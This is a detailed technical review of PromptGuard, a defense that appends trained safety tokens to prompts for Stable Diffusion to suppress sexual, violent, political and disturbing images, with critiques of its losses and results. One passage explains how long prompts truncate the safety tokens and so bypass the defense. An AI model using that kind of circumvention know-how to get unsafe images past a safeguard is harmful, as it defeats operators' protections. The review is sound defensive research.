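# PromptGuard: a learned safety prompt for text-to-image models

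## What PromptGuard is and the ideas behind it

PromptGuard is a defense against unsafe pictures from text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt. In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) train a few artificial words and append them to every prompt a user sends, so that the model draws a safe picture where it would have drawn an unsafe one. The model itself is unchanged. They are worried about misuse because people already use such models to make sexual abuse imagery and political fakes.

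PromptGuard adds four safety tokens after the user's prompt, one each for sexually explicit, violent, political and disturbing content. Each token is a vector, a list of numbers that Yuan and colleagues found by training, and it need not match any word. Together, the four tokens form the safety prompt. For a harmless prompt such as "The vibrant colors of a garden in full bloom", an example from the paper's diagram of the method, the picture should come out much as it would have without the tokens. If the user asked for a nude in the garden, the same four tokens should push the model towards a clothed figure. In the paper's main test, an automatic classifier still labeled 5.84% of the pictures from unsafe prompts as unsafe.

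The paper first appeared in January 2025 and reached its fifth version in May 2026. Its lead authors are Lingzhi Yuan, who did the work during an internship at the University of Chicago, and Xinfeng Li of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The tests grew from three sets of prompts to five, with the added sets containing jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request so that it passes a safeguard. The extended version on the project website has "tifs" in its file name, the usual abbreviation of *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, and its acknowledgments thank "the editors and reviewers". These details strongly suggest a journal version but don't prove that the journal has published it. Meta's Prompt Guard is a different system, a classifier that screens text sent to language models.

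### From prompt to picture

PromptGuard builds on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly released diffusion model from 2022. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

First, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one its number in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table then maps each number to a vector called a token embedding, which has 768 entries in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The model works with 77 token positions and pads shorter prompts to that length, according to *ACE* (2025), a paper on removing concepts from text-to-image models. The safety prompt takes four of these positions.

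The row of embeddings then passes through the text encoder, a network called CLIP that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Its layers mix the vectors, so the output at "garden" also carries some information from "vibrant colors". Each position takes in information from earlier positions but not later ones. Because the safety prompt sits at the end, its tokens cannot alter the vectors of the user's own words, which reach the image generator exactly as they would have without PromptGuard. The safety tokens add their own vectors, which depend on everything before them, and change the vectors of the end marker and padding that follow.

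The denoising network, a U-Net, works on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. At each step it estimates how much of the latent is noise, and the sampler removes part of the estimated noise. Text enters through cross-attention, which *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes as a map that aligns regions of the image with the relevant pieces of text. The network computes a query vector q from each region of the unfinished picture, and uses two matrices set during training to compute a key k and a value v from each text vector. It compares q with every key, converts the matches into weights with softmax, and gives the region the weighted sum of the values. Softmax weights add up to one, so any weight a region puts on a safety token is unavailable for "nude". This presumably explains much of how four extra vectors can change a picture while the offending word is still in the prompt. After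 the last step, a decoder expands the latent into a full-size image.

PromptGuard changes this chain only by adding a row to the lookup table for each safety token. It leaves the text encoder's layers, the U-Net and the decoder unchanged.

### The safeguards it competes with

Yuan and colleagues sort earlier safeguards into two kinds. Model alignment changes the image model so that it can no longer generate unsafe images. Content moderation leaves the trained weights unchanged and works on the prompt, the generation process or the finished image.

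Three of the rivals in their tests belong to model alignment:

- Stable Diffusion v2.1 is a later release, which its developer retrained on a large dataset after filters had taken out unsafe material.
- Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites the key and value matrices of cross-attention so that an unwanted concept produces what a harmless "guide" concept would have produced, while a list of other concepts has to come out as before.
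- SafeGen, an earlier method by Xinfeng Li and others, adjusts the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another and take no text, so that its effect does not hang on the wording of the prompt.

The other three count as content moderation:

- The safety filter built into Stable Diffusion inspects the finished picture and blacks it out if it detects unsafe content.
- Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers the text guidance away from unsafe concepts during denoising, and the tests include its "strong" and "max" settings.
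- POSI is a prompt rewriter: Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a small language model to turn unsafe prompts into safe ones before they reach the image model.

The authors speak of eight baselines. That figure includes the unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4 and counts SLD twice, so PromptGuard really has six competitors.

*PromptGuard* objects that model alignment can spoil harmless pictures and takes a lot of computation. The first objection has independent support in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which studies how erasing one concept degrades the generation of others. The second is fair for SafeGen and the retraining behind v2.1, but it hardly fits UCE, which gets its new matrices by solving an equation in closed form, with no gradient training. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps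 UCE as a baseline partly for that reason. PromptGuard needs a training run for every safety token, so UCE may well take less computation to set up.

The authors object to content moderation because extra models and steps slow down every picture, and because a black or blurred image is useless to someone whose request was partly legitimate. SLD and POSI do slow generation down. The built-in filter adds almost no time in the authors' own measurements, so only the objection to black images applies to it. POSI returns a proper picture, and the authors note that its results sometimes look very similar to PromptGuard's. They suggest that both methods find a safe version close to the original request and let the image model draw it as usual.

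Wu and colleagues object that many earlier defenses require access to the inside of the image model, and the objection applies to PromptGuard too. Someone who can only send text to a closed service can still put POSI in front of it, but can't insert a vector into its lookup table, as PromptGuard requires. Yuan and colleagues reply that a company running an image service has full access to its own model, and that such companies are the ones who need the defense. This seems right, but it means PromptGuard is a tool for providers, or for people who run open models themselves and want the protection. A user who downloads an open model can leave the safety prompt off.

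### The system-prompt analogy

The paper presents PromptGuard as a system prompt for image models. In a chatbot, the system prompt is a standing text from the operator that the language model receives along with the user's messages. It sets the model's role and tone and specifies which requests to decline. It adds little overhead and requires no change to the weights.

Some newer image models accept a system prompt, but Stable Diffusion v1.4 treats all the text it receives as a description of the picture. If an operator put "you are an ethical assistant, do not draw nudity" in front of the user's words, the encoder would turn "assistant" and "nudity" into vectors like any other words, and the picture could easily end up with more of both. Yuan and colleagues therefore searched among vectors instead of sentences, and they call the result an "implicit system prompt".

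The comparison to a system prompt fits how an operator would use PromptGuard, since the operator adds the same thing to every request, the user does not write it, and the model's weights do not change. But the comparison is misleading about how PromptGuard works. A system prompt is a readable instruction, which a language model can interpret because developers have trained it to follow instructions. A safety token is a point in the embedding space that, after training, shifts images in the wanted direction without containing any instruction.

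An operator can read a system prompt to see what it forbids, and can edit one clause when the policy changes. To learn what a safety token suppresses, the operator has to generate images and inspect them, and a new policy requires new training. *The Safety Operator* (2026) similarly objects that learned safety prompts for language models can't be exported as readable text or used through a text-only interface. A language model can also decline a request and say why. Stable Diffusion v1.4 always generates an image, so with PromptGuard the user gets a different image and no explanation.

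### Where the technique comes from

The method comes from work on language models that was unrelated to safety. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) adapted a large language model to a task without retraining it or searching for the right wording by hand. They placed p new vectors before the n token embeddings of the input, fed all p + n vectors to the frozen model, and trained only the new ones. These trained vectors are called a soft prompt.

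For the biggest version of Google's T5 model, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers, while the model has 11 billion. With that model, soft prompts matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. The standard prompt in these tests had 100 vectors, but the biggest model did well even with one, while most smaller models needed more. PromptGuard is at the low end of this range, with one vector per category and 3,072 trained numbers in all.

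Lester and colleagues also tried to interpret their trained prompts by looking up the real words closest to each vector. These words often formed tight clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts made little sense when read as sequences. A trained vector can therefore lie among related words without expressing a statement that anyone could check.

The step to pictures came a year later with textual inversion. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, took three to five photographs of an object, say somebody's favorite toy, and learned one new word for it. The user could then ask for an oil painting of that toy, or for the toy on a beach. To find the word's vector v, they add random noise ε to a photograph's latent, have the frozen network estimate the noise from a prompt that contains the new word, and adjust v to make the average error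 as small as possible:

minimize over v: the average of ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

Here z is the noisy latent, t is the step in the noising process, ε̂ is the network's estimate, and c is the text encoder's output for the prompt. Only c depends on v. Learning one word took 5,000 training steps, or about two hours.

Two of their findings matter for PromptGuard. A single vector captured an object about as well as two or three did, and it combined better with the rest of the prompt. They also found that vectors far from those of real words reproduced the object more faithfully, but the model then followed the other words much less well. A safety token runs the same risk, and the users who would notice are the harmless ones, who want the image to match the rest of their prompt.

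Gal and colleagues also tried something close to a safeguard. They learned a replacement for the word "doctor" from a small, deliberately diverse set of images, and the doctors in the resulting pictures varied more in apparent gender and ethnicity. The new word had to replace "doctor" in the prompt, whereas PromptGuard keeps the user's words and adds its own to every prompt.

Yuan and colleagues again cite work on language models for the idea of training a soft prompt for safety. Zheng, Yin and colleagues found in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) that written safety prompts work unevenly. With a short safety prompt, a model from Mistral still complied with 55% of harmful queries, while models with heavy safety training, such as Llama 2's chat version, could start to refuse harmless ones. Their method starts with the embeddings of a written safety prompt and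 trains them. The trained prompt moves the model's internal representations of harmful queries along a direction associated with refusal, and moves those of harmless queries the opposite way.

That recipe does not carry over directly to Stable Diffusion v1.4, because the model has no refusal behavior that a prompt could strengthen. The training has to provide examples of safe responses to unsafe requests. PromptGuard uses pairs of images, training the prompt to steer the model away from an unsafe image and towards an edited, safe version of the same scene.

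## How the safety tokens are trained

### The training pictures

Yuan and colleagues built their image pairs from 789 malicious prompts (requests for unsafe content). GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, wrote 47.4% of them, following instructions that presented the task as safety research. Another 27.25% come from Unsafe Diffusion, an earlier study of unsafe image generation, and 25.35% from a public scraper for adult content. The paper is unclear about whether 789 is the number for each category or for all four. All four seems more likely, because the paper gives only one breakdown by source. In that case, each token would have had roughly 200 malicious prompts if the categories were about equal in size.

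Training also uses benign prompts, which ask for nothing unsafe, to keep the tokens from spoiling ordinary pictures. GPT-4o wrote about 500, and the authors picked 200 by hand, on animals, food, people, landscapes, transport and home scenes. These six topics follow COCO, a collection of captioned photographs whose captions also serve as the benign prompts in the paper's tests. None of the training prompts come from COCO, but the shared topics make the test fairly easy. Adding technology and art made almost no difference to how well benign pictures matched their prompts, and PromptGuard concludes that six topics are enough. That may be right for everyday photographs, but we can't learn much from COCO captions about how the tokens affect requests for, say, abstract paintings.

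Stable Diffusion v1.4 then generated an image for every prompt. For a benign prompt, this image is the training target, so a token that leaves the image unchanged does well. Each malicious prompt also needed a second image, showing a safe version of the same scene.

They made it with SDEdit, an image-editing method that Chenlin Meng and others published in 2022. SDEdit adds enough noise to a finished picture to wipe out the details but leave the broad arrangement of shapes and colors. A diffusion model then removes the noise while following a new prompt. Too little noise leaves the unsafe part in the picture, and too much removes the layout as well. Yuan and colleagues do not say how much they used.

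For sexually explicit pictures, the new prompt was always "Fully dressed person, safe for work." For the other three categories, GPT-4o rewrote each malicious prompt into a safe one. The fixed prompt does not mention the scene, so if the original picture showed a nude figure in a garden, the new one could keep the garden only from what remained of it after noise was added. But every sexual pair trains the token towards the same target, a clothed person, which is probably easier for a single vector to learn than many different replacements.

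The authors describe SDEdit as changing only the unsafe regions, but in its ordinary form it adds noise to the whole picture, so small changes elsewhere are likely. They inspected the pairs by hand, discarding originals that already looked safe and checking that each edited picture was safe and had kept its layout. They also suggest that newer editing methods could produce better pairs. *PromptSafe* (2025), a related defense, trains on unsafe prompts matched with safe rewrites instead of image pairs.

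### The two losses

PromptGuard trains each safety token in its own run, which changes only that token's vector. The paper gives two reasons for this. The four kinds of content look very different, so a single vector might receive contradictory corrections and might lack the capacity for all of them. Separate tokens also let an operator leave one out or add a new category later. Both reasons are sensible, but the paper does not compare separate tokens with a single token trained on all four categories, so it's hard to say how much the separation helps.

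A training step is much like one in textual inversion, except that the trained token comes at the end of the prompt. AdamW, a standard optimizer, adjusts the token's vector based on the U-Net's errors. The symbol e denotes the average squared error, ‖ε − ε̂(z)‖², where ε is the noise in the latent z and ε̂(z) is the U-Net's estimate of ε.

For a benign prompt, the loss is just this error on the benign picture:

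L_b = e_ben

For a malicious prompt, the U-Net makes two estimates, one for the original unsafe picture and one for the edited safe picture. The text is the same both times, namely the malicious prompt followed by the safety token. The loss combines the two errors:

L_m = −λ · e_org + (1 − λ) · e_tgt

The term with the minus sign trains the token to worsen the estimate for the unsafe picture, and the other term trains it to improve the estimate for the safe one. If this works, the model treats "nude woman" plus the token as a description of the clothed picture. λ is the weight on moving away from the unsafe picture, and 1 − λ is the weight on moving towards the safe one.

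Yuan and colleagues print the losses in a different form. Their malicious loss is

L_m = −λ · [Σ ε̂(z_org) − Σ ε_org] + (1 − λ) · [Σ ε̂(z_tgt) − Σ ε_tgt]

where the sums run over the noise steps, and the benign loss is a similar plain difference. There is no square or norm anywhere. This cannot be the loss they actually ran. The noise has as many entries as the latent, so each bracket is a whole array of numbers, while an optimizer needs a single number to minimize. Adding up the entries would not fix it. The benign loss, for example, could then keep falling as the estimates became more and more negative, without the estimates ever matching the true noise.

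The loss is most naturally read as squared error, which is the usual choice for diffusion models and the one Gal and colleagues used for textual inversion. The sample code on the PromptGuard weights page also loads the tokens with a function made for textual inversion, which suggests that PromptGuard adapted an existing training program.

PromptGuard does not weight the benign and malicious losses against each other. Each training example uses the loss that fits it, so the balance depends on how often each kind appears. The paper calls mixing in benign examples "adversarial training", but that term normally means training on inputs designed to fool the model, which PromptGuard's training data does not contain. Its results against jailbreak prompts therefore come from tokens trained without any such prompts.

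### What λ changes

Suppose, for example, that a change to the token raises the error on the unsafe picture by 0.05 and lowers the error on the safe picture by 0.05. Both changes are intended, and together they lower the malicious loss by 0.05, whatever the value of λ.

Now suppose that both errors rise by 0.05, so the model has become worse at both pictures. The loss changes by

−λ · 0.05 + (1 − λ) · 0.05 = 0.05 · (1 − 2λ)

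At λ = 0.4 this is +0.01, a small penalty. At λ = 0.7 it is −0.02, so the loss goes down and training moves the vector further in that direction. The general pattern is easier to see if we rewrite the loss:

L_m = ½ · (e_tgt − e_org) + (½ − λ) · (e_tgt + e_org)

The difference term is the same for every λ, so λ only controls the weight on the sum of the two errors. That weight is negative when λ is above 0.5. The malicious loss then favors bad predictions in general, and only the benign loss counteracts this.

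Such damage is easy to produce, since the two pictures share most of their content. A token that makes the model worse at drawing gardens raises both errors. The benign loss protects gardens in benign prompts, but it doesn't penalize a token that ruins the garden only when the prompt also contains "nude". A ruined picture would probably still count as a success in the tests, because a nudity classifier won't detect any nudity. The paper reports that its sample images match the malicious prompt less well at larger λ, which is consistent with this.

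For each category, Yuan and colleagues trained tokens at seven values of λ, for 1,000 steps each, and tested every token alone. In the table below, the number before each slash is the unsafe ratio, the percentage of generated images that an automatic classifier labels unsafe. The number after it is the CLIP score on benign prompts, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. A good token has a low unsafe ratio and a high CLIP score. The top row gives the unprotected model's figures from the paper's main test.

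| λ | Sexually explicit | Violent | Political | Disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 71.17 / 26.52 | 30.00 / 26.52 | 36.17 / 26.52 | 19.50 / 26.52 |
| 0.1 | 38.50 / 26.27 | 30.00 / 26.07 | 26.50 / 26.22 | 11.00 / 26.15 |
| 0.2 | 20.00 / 26.33 | 28.50 / 26.22 | 12.50 / 26.16 | 13.00 / 26.14 |
| 0.3 | 18.50 / 26.06 | 27.00 / 26.04 | 17.00 / 25.86 | 16.00 / 26.16 |
| 0.4 | 12.00 / 26.33 | 22.00 / 25.79 | 7.00 / 24.31 | 11.50 / 26.11 |
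| 0.5 | 30.50 / 26.42 | 25.00 / 25.53 | 9.50 / 25.65 | 5.00 / 25.91 |
| 0.6 | 9.00 / 25.13 | 13.50 / 24.98 | 16.00 / 25.48 | 21.00 / 26.40 |
| 0.7 | 3.50 / 23.84 | 19.00 / 26.00 | 6.00 / 22.29 | 3.00 / 26.04 |

The sexual column fits the arithmetic well. As λ rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the unsafe ratio falls from 38.5% to 3.5% and the CLIP score falls from 26.27 to 23.84, with almost all of the CLIP drop coming above 0.5. The political token also has by far its worst CLIP score at 0.7. But the violent and disturbing tokens lose little at 0.7, so raising λ above 0.5 risks a large drop in CLIP score but does not cause one in every run.

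The unsafe ratios also jump around as λ changes. The sexual token's ratio is 12% at λ = 0.4, 30.5% at 0.5 and 9% at 0.6. The disturbing token's goes from 5% to 21% to 3% over the last three settings, and 21% is no better than using no token. Every unsafe ratio in the sweep is a multiple of half a percentage point, as it would be with 200 test images per setting. With that many images, the standard error is at most about 3.5 points, too small to explain jumps of 16 or 18. The most likely cause is unstable training, with two runs at nearly the same λ able to produce quite different vectors. The paper gives only one result per setting, without the repeated runs that would show whether this is the cause.

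The outliers, the sexual token at 0.5 and the disturbing token at 0.6, each have the highest CLIP score in their column, close to that of the unprotected model. These vectors seem to have had little effect, good or bad.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that λ between 0.6 and 0.7 consistently removes the most unsafe content, "without compromising benign content quality". The numbers don't really support this. At 0.6, the disturbing token gives its worst result and the political token gives one of its weaker ones. At 0.7, the political token lowers the CLIP score by 4.2 points and the sexual token lowers it by 2.7, and no rival safeguard lowers it that much in the main test.

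For a separate test of single tokens, the authors used more cautious values of λ: 0.4 for sexual and violent content, 0.2 for political content and 0.5 for disturbing content. None of these is above the point where the loss starts to favor bad predictions. The same settings may also have produced the headline result of 5.84%, but the authors do not say.

### How long to train

The authors also varied how long they trained the sexual token. They do not state which λ they used, but it was almost certainly 0.4, because the result at 1,000 steps is identical to the one for λ = 0.4 in the sweep.

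| Training steps | Unsafe ratio (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22.50 | 26.15 |
| 1,000 | 12.00 | 26.33 |
| 1,500 | 6.50 | 25.82 |
| 2,000 | 7.50 | 26.04 |
| 2,500 | 11.00 | 26.23 |
| 3,000 | 2.50 | 26.12 |

More training generally lowers the unsafe ratio, though again not steadily. Yuan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 1,500 steps to balance safety and training time. They report an unsafe ratio of about 6.5% in that range, but that is the figure for 1,500 steps, and the ratio at 1,000 is nearly twice as high.

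In the last row, the sexual token reaches 2.5% with a CLIP score of 26.12 after 3,000 steps at λ = 0.4. In the λ sweep, it reaches 3.5% with a score of 23.84 after 1,000 steps at λ = 0.7. Longer training at a moderate λ therefore gave about the same protection with much less harm to benign pictures. These are single results from an unstable procedure, so they need repeating, but someone training a new token should probably try more steps before raising λ past 0.5. The 2,000 extra steps are a small burden because an operator trains a token once and then uses it on every picture.

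### Adding the tokens to a prompt

After training, the operator joins the tokens and appends them to every prompt. The sample code on the PromptGuard weights page loads each vector under a made-up name and adds the names, separated by spaces, after the user's prompt. PromptGuard's file for the violent token is only 3.19 kilobytes, about the size expected for 768 four-byte numbers and a short header.

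The paper describes a four-token version of PromptGuard, but the weights page recommends loading only the sexual, political and disturbing tokens for a better balance between safety and benign pictures. The violent token was the weakest in the λ sweep, where it never got below 13.5%, so leaving it out may not reduce safety much. The sample code also switches off Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter. PromptGuard doesn't require this, so an operator could keep the filter as a second check on the finished picture.

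Each safety token is trained alone at the end of a prompt, but the tokens are used together. The last token's output then depends on the safety tokens before it, a combination that never occurred in training. The authors argue that the encoder merges the tokens' meanings as it would with ordinary words, and the joined tokens do remove more unsafe content than most single ones. The authors do not test whether the order of the tokens matters.

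Because the safety prompt is a suffix, it can affect only its own positions and later ones. The benign prompt from earlier, "The vibrant colors of a garden in full bloom", fills ten of the 77 positions, counting one token per word plus the start marker. The safety tokens fill four, and the end-of-text token and padding fill the other 63. The safety prompt can therefore influence 67 of the 77 vectors that reach the U-Net.

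The end-of-text token is probably the most important of these. *SafeGuider*, which studies Stable Diffusion's text encoder and builds a defense on it, found that this token summarizes the meaning of the whole prompt, and that its vectors follow different patterns for benign prompts and prompts written to evade safeguards. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the padding consists of more copies of the same token, so a suffix that shifts this summary does so at many positions. Yuan and colleagues do not measure how much each position contributes to the effect.

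Long prompts can push out the safety tokens, which come after the user's text. The start and end markers take two of the 77 positions, which leaves 75 for text, or 71 for the user once the four safety tokens are added. The standard Stable Diffusion pipeline in Diffusers, the library that the sample code uses, cuts text over the limit from the end, so it removes the safety tokens first. A prompt of 75 tokens or more would push out all four, and the model would draw it with no protection from PromptGuard. A user could do this by accident with a very detailed description, or on purpose with filler words. The operator can prevent this by cutting the user's text to 71 tokens before adding the safety prompt, but neither the paper nor the sample code includes this step.

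## How much unsafe content it removes, and at what cost

### The test prompts and the two classifiers

The main test counts how many pictures generated from unsafe prompts are still unsafe. Yuan and colleagues took the sexual prompts from NSFW-200, a set from an earlier study of jailbreak prompts, and the violent, political and disturbing prompts from I2P, a collection drawn from a public gallery of AI pictures. They had GPT-4o sort the I2P prompts again using written definitions, because some of I2P's labels were wrong and its categories did not match the paper's four. They mention no human check of this sorting. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a newer benchmark, criticizes existing collections of risky prompts, including I2P, for the same reliance on automatic labels.

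Two automatic classifiers then labeled the pictures. The first, from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), sorts unsafe images into five kinds: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. It is "multi-headed", meaning it has a small separate detector for each kind, and each detector works from CLIP's description of the picture. This classifier is not a fully independent check, because about a quarter of PromptGuard's training prompts come from the same study. The second, LlavaGuard, is a language model that can also read pictures, and it compares each picture with a safety policy.

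*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the team behind the first classifier, reports the classifier's F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe with the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier catches, and a perfect score is 1. On AI-generated pictures, the classifier scored 0.815 for sexual content, 0.780 for "shocking" content (the nearest match to PromptGuard's disturbing category), 0.744 for political content and 0.533 for violence. PromptGuard's violence figures on this classifier are therefore the least reliable. The three people who labeled the pictures agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the error is probably disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

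Rankings are more reliable than single percentages. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four safety classifiers on the same pictures. The share labeled unsafe differed about twofold between classifiers, but all four ranked the main groups of pictures in the same order.

Yuan and colleagues name two limits of their evaluation, its dependence on automatic classifiers and the lack of a large human study. They ruled out such a study because it would expose people to toxic pictures. That is a good reason not to recruit hundreds of strangers, but they could surely have checked a small sample. Qu and colleagues labeled almost 13,000 pictures themselves, and labeling a few hundred of PromptGuard's would have given some idea of what the classifiers miss.

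### The main result

PromptGuard lowers the average unsafe ratio from 39.21% to 5.84% on the first classifier and from 38.46% to 6.18% on LlavaGuard. In the table, the number before each slash is from the first classifier, and the number after it is from LlavaGuard.

| System | Sexual | Violent | Political | Disturbing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense (v1.4) | 71.17 / 72.17 | 30.00 / 43.67 | 36.17 / 21.83 | 19.50 / 16.17 | 39.21 / 38.46 |
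| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 45.67 / 53.12 | 33.83 / 41.30 | 38.83 / 13.67 | 19.67 / 10.83 | 34.50 / 29.73 |
| UCE | 1.83 / 11.33 | 8.17 / 17.67 | 29.83 / 19.83 | 7.83 / 7.17 | 11.92 / 14.00 |
| SafeGen | 2.20 / 11.50 | 30.83 / 41.50 | 33.00 / 18.83 | 20.33 / 11.67 | 21.59 / 20.88 |
| Built-in filter | 15.67 / 16.83 | 25.33 / 39.17 | 32.17 / 19.33 | 16.17 / 12.33 | 22.34 / 21.92 |
| SLD strong | 41.83 / 44.00 | 13.83 / 17.00 | 35.67 / 9.33 | 8.33 / 2.50 | 24.92 / 18.21 |
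| SLD max | 36.33 / 33.34 | 9.67 / 16.83 | 37.33 / 8.00 | 8.33 / 4.33 | 22.92 / 15.63 |
| POSI | 45.17 / 46.17 | 18.50 / 24.50 | 34.67 / 12.83 | 13.17 / 7.17 | 27.88 / 22.67 |
| PromptGuard | 1.50 / 3.83 | 5.17 / 11.83 | 12.17 / 7.23 | 4.50 / 1.83 | 5.84 / 6.18 |

PromptGuard has the lowest ratio in every category on both classifiers. UCE is the best rival on average.

Two averages in the table differ from those printed in the paper. The paper gives UCE an average of 12.54% on the first classifier, but UCE's four category figures average 11.92%. UCE's sexual figure was 4.33% in the first version of the paper, and the authors evidently changed it to 1.83% without recomputing the average. SafeGen's printed average of 23.92% has a similar problem and should be 21.59%. This correction moves SafeGen ahead of the built-in filter and SLD max, but PromptGuard stays first and UCE second.

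The paper does not say how many pictures each percentage is based on, but it was probably 600, because all but one of the 36 category figures from the first classifier correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 600. That would be three pictures for each of the 200 prompts in NSFW-200. If so, PromptGuard produced 9 unsafe pictures from the sexual prompts and UCE produced 11, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap is much wider with LlavaGuard, at about 23 pictures for PromptGuard and 68 for UCE. *PromptSafe* also found a much wider gap in a later re-test, which put PromptGuard's overall average at 6.22%.

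PromptGuard's overall lead over UCE is far too large to be chance, but on the first classifier nearly three quarters of it comes from political content. Without that category, PromptGuard still leads on both classifiers, averaging 3.7% unsafe images to UCE's 5.9% on the first and 5.8% to 12.1% on LlavaGuard.

Some of the methods compared with PromptGuard were not designed to cover all four categories. The built-in filter targets sexual concepts, as Qu and colleagues note, and it does fairly well on sexual prompts and poorly on the rest. For UCE, Yuan and colleagues followed its published instructions and erased the unsafe concepts listed there, but they do not say whether those included any political concepts. SafeGen's public version covers only sexual content, so they trained a separate SafeGen model on PromptGuard's data for each other category and tested each model on its own kind of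 prompt. SafeGen still hardly reduced violent, political or disturbing content, according to the first classifier.

### What joining the tokens adds

The authors also tested each safety token alone, on prompts from its own category and from the other three. The table shows the unsafe ratio on the first classifier, with prompts in rows and tokens in columns.

| Prompts | No token | Sexual token | Violent token | Political token | Disturbing token | All four | All four, if independent |
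|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 71.17 | 12.00 | 21.50 | 41.17 | 51.83 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Violent | 30.00 | 15.00 | 22.00 | 25.33 | 22.17 | 5.17 | 6.9 |
| Political | 36.17 | 33.17 | 30.33 | 12.50 | 35.17 | 12.17 | 9.3 |
| Disturbing | 19.50 | 11.83 | 11.50 | 14.83 | 11.00 | 4.50 | 3.0 |

Every token removes some unsafe content outside its own category. The sexual token works better on violent prompts than the violent token does, leaving 15% instead of 22%. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because the violent prompts in training differ too much from those in the test.

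This overlap explains most of the benefit of joining the tokens. On sexual prompts, the sexual token alone leaves 17% of the unsafe pictures that the undefended model would draw, the violent token 30%, the political token 58% and the disturbing token 73%. If the tokens acted independently, all four together would leave the product of these shares, about 2.1%. The undefended model's unsafe ratio is 71.17%, so this predicts a ratio of 1.5%, and the measured ratio is 1.50%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the other categories, where the predictions are rougher but in the right order.

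Combining the four tokens barely helps with political content, lowering the unsafe ratio from 12.50% to 12.17%, because the other three tokens have almost no effect on political images. The measured ratio is somewhat higher than the calculation predicts, so the extra tokens may slightly weaken the political one.

The comparison also overstates the gain from joining on disturbing content, because its disturbing token had only 500 training steps. With 1,000 steps at the same λ, a single token left 5%, close to the joined prompt's 4.5%. The clear benefits of joining are on sexual and violent prompts.

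### Adding a fifth token

To test whether an operator can add a category later, Yuan and colleagues trained a fifth token for self-harm. The undefended model produced unsafe images in 44.5% of cases. The original four tokens, none trained for self-harm as a separate category, cut this to 14.5%. The rate was 23.5% with the self-harm token alone and 10.33% with all five tokens.

The extension works, but the first four tokens had already achieved most of the reduction. The fifth also makes images from benign prompts match those prompts less closely. Their CLIP score was 26.52 without a defense, 25.96 with four tokens and 25.68 with five, so the fifth token increased the total loss by half. Adding more narrow categories would probably lower the score further.

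PromptGuard also says that adding a new token does not weaken the existing ones, but it reports no results for the original four categories with the fifth token in place. The small shortfall on political prompts is a reason to check whether the new token weakens the others.

### Whether political pictures are unsafe

The sexual, violent and disturbing categories resemble what most image services restrict, but the political category is harder to defend. The definition GPT-4o used to sort the test prompts covers "political ideas, politicians, and movements", and lists protests and ballot boxes alongside hateful symbols and negative stereotypes. One of the paper's examples of a political prompt is "Donald Trump as a wizard".

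Yuan and colleagues give political content a separate category because of misinformation and deepfakes of public figures. This is a serious worry, since a realistic fake picture of a candidate taking a bribe could spread widely before anyone corrected it. The category also covers ideological hate speech. Qu and colleagues had already included "political" in their list of unsafe categories, which they took from the content policy of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator.

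But a company's rules for its own product are a weak basis for calling something unsafe in general. Much of what the definition covers is lawful expression, such as satire, campaign posters, or illustrations for election articles. A deepfake does harm because people mistake it for a real photograph, but the definition applies even to pictures that would not deceive anyone, such as the wizard. Qu, quoted by the German science news service idw, says "there needs to be a trade-off between freedom and security of content", although she favors strict rules against unsafe images spreading on mainstream platforms.

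The two classifiers disagree most about political pictures. On the first, SLD max leaves 37.33% of them unsafe, slightly more than with no defense. On LlavaGuard it leaves 8%, almost as low as PromptGuard. This is probably because the first classifier has a detector for political pictures as such, while LlavaGuard's standard policy covers hate, violence and other harms but has no category for politics. SLD may be removing the hateful or violent parts of these pictures and leaving the politicians in. That would be the better result for many operators, but the first classifier would still label the pictures unsafe. The paper's claim that all the rivals handle political content poorly therefore holds only on the first classifier.

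An operator could leave out the political token. By the same rough calculation as before, this would raise the unsafe ratio on sexual prompts only from about 1.5% to 2.6%. But the political category also includes hate symbols and stereotypes, so dropping the token to allow cartoons of presidents would also remove the protection meant to stop racist propaganda. Separate tokens for hate and for deceptive pictures of real people would make more sense, and Yuan and colleagues suggest a hate-symbol token as future work.

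The other definitions are also broad. "Violent" includes weapons and wars, and "disturbing" includes monsters, which would cover much history and fantasy illustration. Changing such a picture counts as a success for PromptGuard in the test, and the measures of harm to benign pictures don't include it because they use only everyday COCO captions.

### The cost to harmless pictures

To check for drawbacks on benign prompts, the authors measured how well the picture matches its prompt, how much it resembles a reference photograph, and how long it takes to generate.

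| System | CLIP score (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense (v1.4) | 26.52 | 0.637 | 1.38 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 26.28 | 0.625 | 2.51 |
| UCE | 25.35 | 0.643 | 6.03 |
| SafeGen | 26.56 | 0.640 | 1.41 |
| Built-in filter | 26.46 | 0.638 | 1.39 |
| SLD strong | 24.97 | 0.647 | 6.70 |
| SLD max | 24.31 | 0.655 | 7.06 |
| POSI | 25.00 | 0.643 | 6.15 |
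| PromptGuard | 25.96 | 0.646 | 1.39 |

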